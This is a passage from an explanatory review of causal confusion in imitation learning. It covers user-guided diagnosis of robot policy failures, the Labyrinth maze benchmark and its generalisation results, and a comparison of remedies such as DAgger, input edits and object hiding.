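The study also argues that an information bottleneck can't solve the problem, because a misleading feature helps predict the expert's action and so survives compression. The results only partly support this. A bottleneck raised the Pong score from 3.2 to 8.2, while OREO reached 14.2, and the bottleneck did better than OREO in the game CrazyClimber.

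### Asking a user after a failure

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu et al., 2023) uses a failure to find out what the policy depends on. Suppose a home robot has learned to fetch ceramic mugs and crashes when its user wants a glass one. The user demonstrates the task once. A program then changes as few features of the scene as possible to make the policy's actions nearly match the user's at every step. If changing the mug from glass to ceramic is enough, the user sees the failed run next to the successful one and decides whether the material should have mattered. If it shouldn't have, the program makes copies of the demonstration with mugs of other materials and trains the policy further on them.

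The same procedure would reveal that the policy relies on the lamp. After the car runs a red light and the driver demonstrates braking, the search would show that switching on the lamp makes the policy brake. The driver would immediately see that the lamp shouldn't matter.

In a pilot study, none of five participants could identify the relevant features better than chance without this help. In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses about failures in three simulated environments. They identified the changed feature significantly more often when they saw the edited run as well as the failure, and their better answers led to better policies after further training.

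When the feature mattered for the task, participants correctly kept it 79% of the time. The other 21% of answers could make a policy worse, because the program would train it to ignore a feature that the task depends on. A user who wants only the blue mug but wrongly agrees that colour is irrelevant would get a robot that brings any mug.

The method also requires an image editor and a list of features that includes the one at fault. In the experiments, Peng and colleagues tried every possible edit, which would be impractical in a cluttered kitchen. An ideal demonstrator supplied the corrected runs, so the study didn't test whether users could provide suitable ones. The robot has to fail first, so a developer who wants to find the fault before use has to stage the failure in a test.

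### Separating training from test situations

Standard benchmarks often don't produce the failures that would reveal a wrong abstraction. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) recorded one expert run of MountainCar and replayed its actions in 100 new runs, ignoring the state. The average score was −104.87, better than the −110 that counts as solving the task. On the hopping robot task, copying the expert's action from the most similar recorded state scored 3,530, compared with the expert's 3,536.

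Their benchmark, Labyrinth, uses mazes instead. It stores each maze as a graph and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the structure, to ensure that no maze appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. In the main experiment, each set had 100 mazes, all five squares by five, with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right. Different mazes can still share a route, so the sets aren't completely separate. Two further tests kept the walls but changed the endpoints. One moved only the start, and the other moved both the start and the goal.

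| Method | Training mazes | New mazes (test set) | Same walls, new start | Same walls, new start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 37% | 2% | 40% | 0% |
| DAgger | 57% | 4% | 62% | 0% |
| Generative adversarial imitation | 61% | 3% | 68% | 0% |
| BCO (infers the expert's actions) | 70% | 3% | 73% | 0% |
| SQIL (reinforcement learning) | 4% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| IUPE (infers the expert's actions) | 75% | 5% | 80% | 0% |

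These numbers make imitation look weaker than it is, because most of the methods hadn't learned the training mazes well. After ten times as much training, plain cloning solved all the training mazes and 34% of the new ones. Adding a larger image encoder raised the share of new mazes solved to 53%, still well below the policy's perfect score on the training mazes.

Moving the goal works as a conflict test. In every demonstration the goal was at the top right, so a policy could learn to go there without using the goal marker. When the marker moved, all six methods failed every time. DAgger's labels didn't help, because Gavenski and Rodrigues collected them only in the training mazes, where the goal never moved.

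### What each remedy requires and misses

The remedies differ most in whether someone has to think of the misleading feature, and in what else they need.

| Remedy | What it needs | Must someone think of the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict test | cases where the two features disagree | yes |
| Input edits | a way to change the feature realistically | yes |
| Mask search | a reward and safe trial runs | no, but the feature must vary in the runs |
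| DAgger | an expert on call and a safe place to fail | no |
| Hiding objects | images and extra training time | no |
| User diagnosis | a failure, a user, a demonstration and an image editor | it must be on the list |

A developer with a simulator and an expert should probably start with DAgger, since it can uncover shortcuts that nobody suspected. Someone who has only recordings can hide objects during training, then edit the images to check the result. Hiding objects gives no evidence by itself that the policy has stopped using the lamp.

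Expert labels and user feedback can't reveal a fault in the abstraction if the person giving them makes the same mistake. A driver who ignores wet roads will mark "go" where a careful driver would slow down, and will see nothing wrong with a policy that ignores them too. A mask search might find this fault if its reward penalises skidding and the trial runs include wet roads.

None of the remedies can identify a missing distinction if it never comes up before use. Suppose φ discards sound because no ambulance passed during the recordings. If no trial run includes a siren either, the driver has no reason to label one, and no failure prompts a user to mention it. An edit could add a siren, but only if someone thought of it. Otherwise, the policy would pass every test and still fail to give way to an ambulance.
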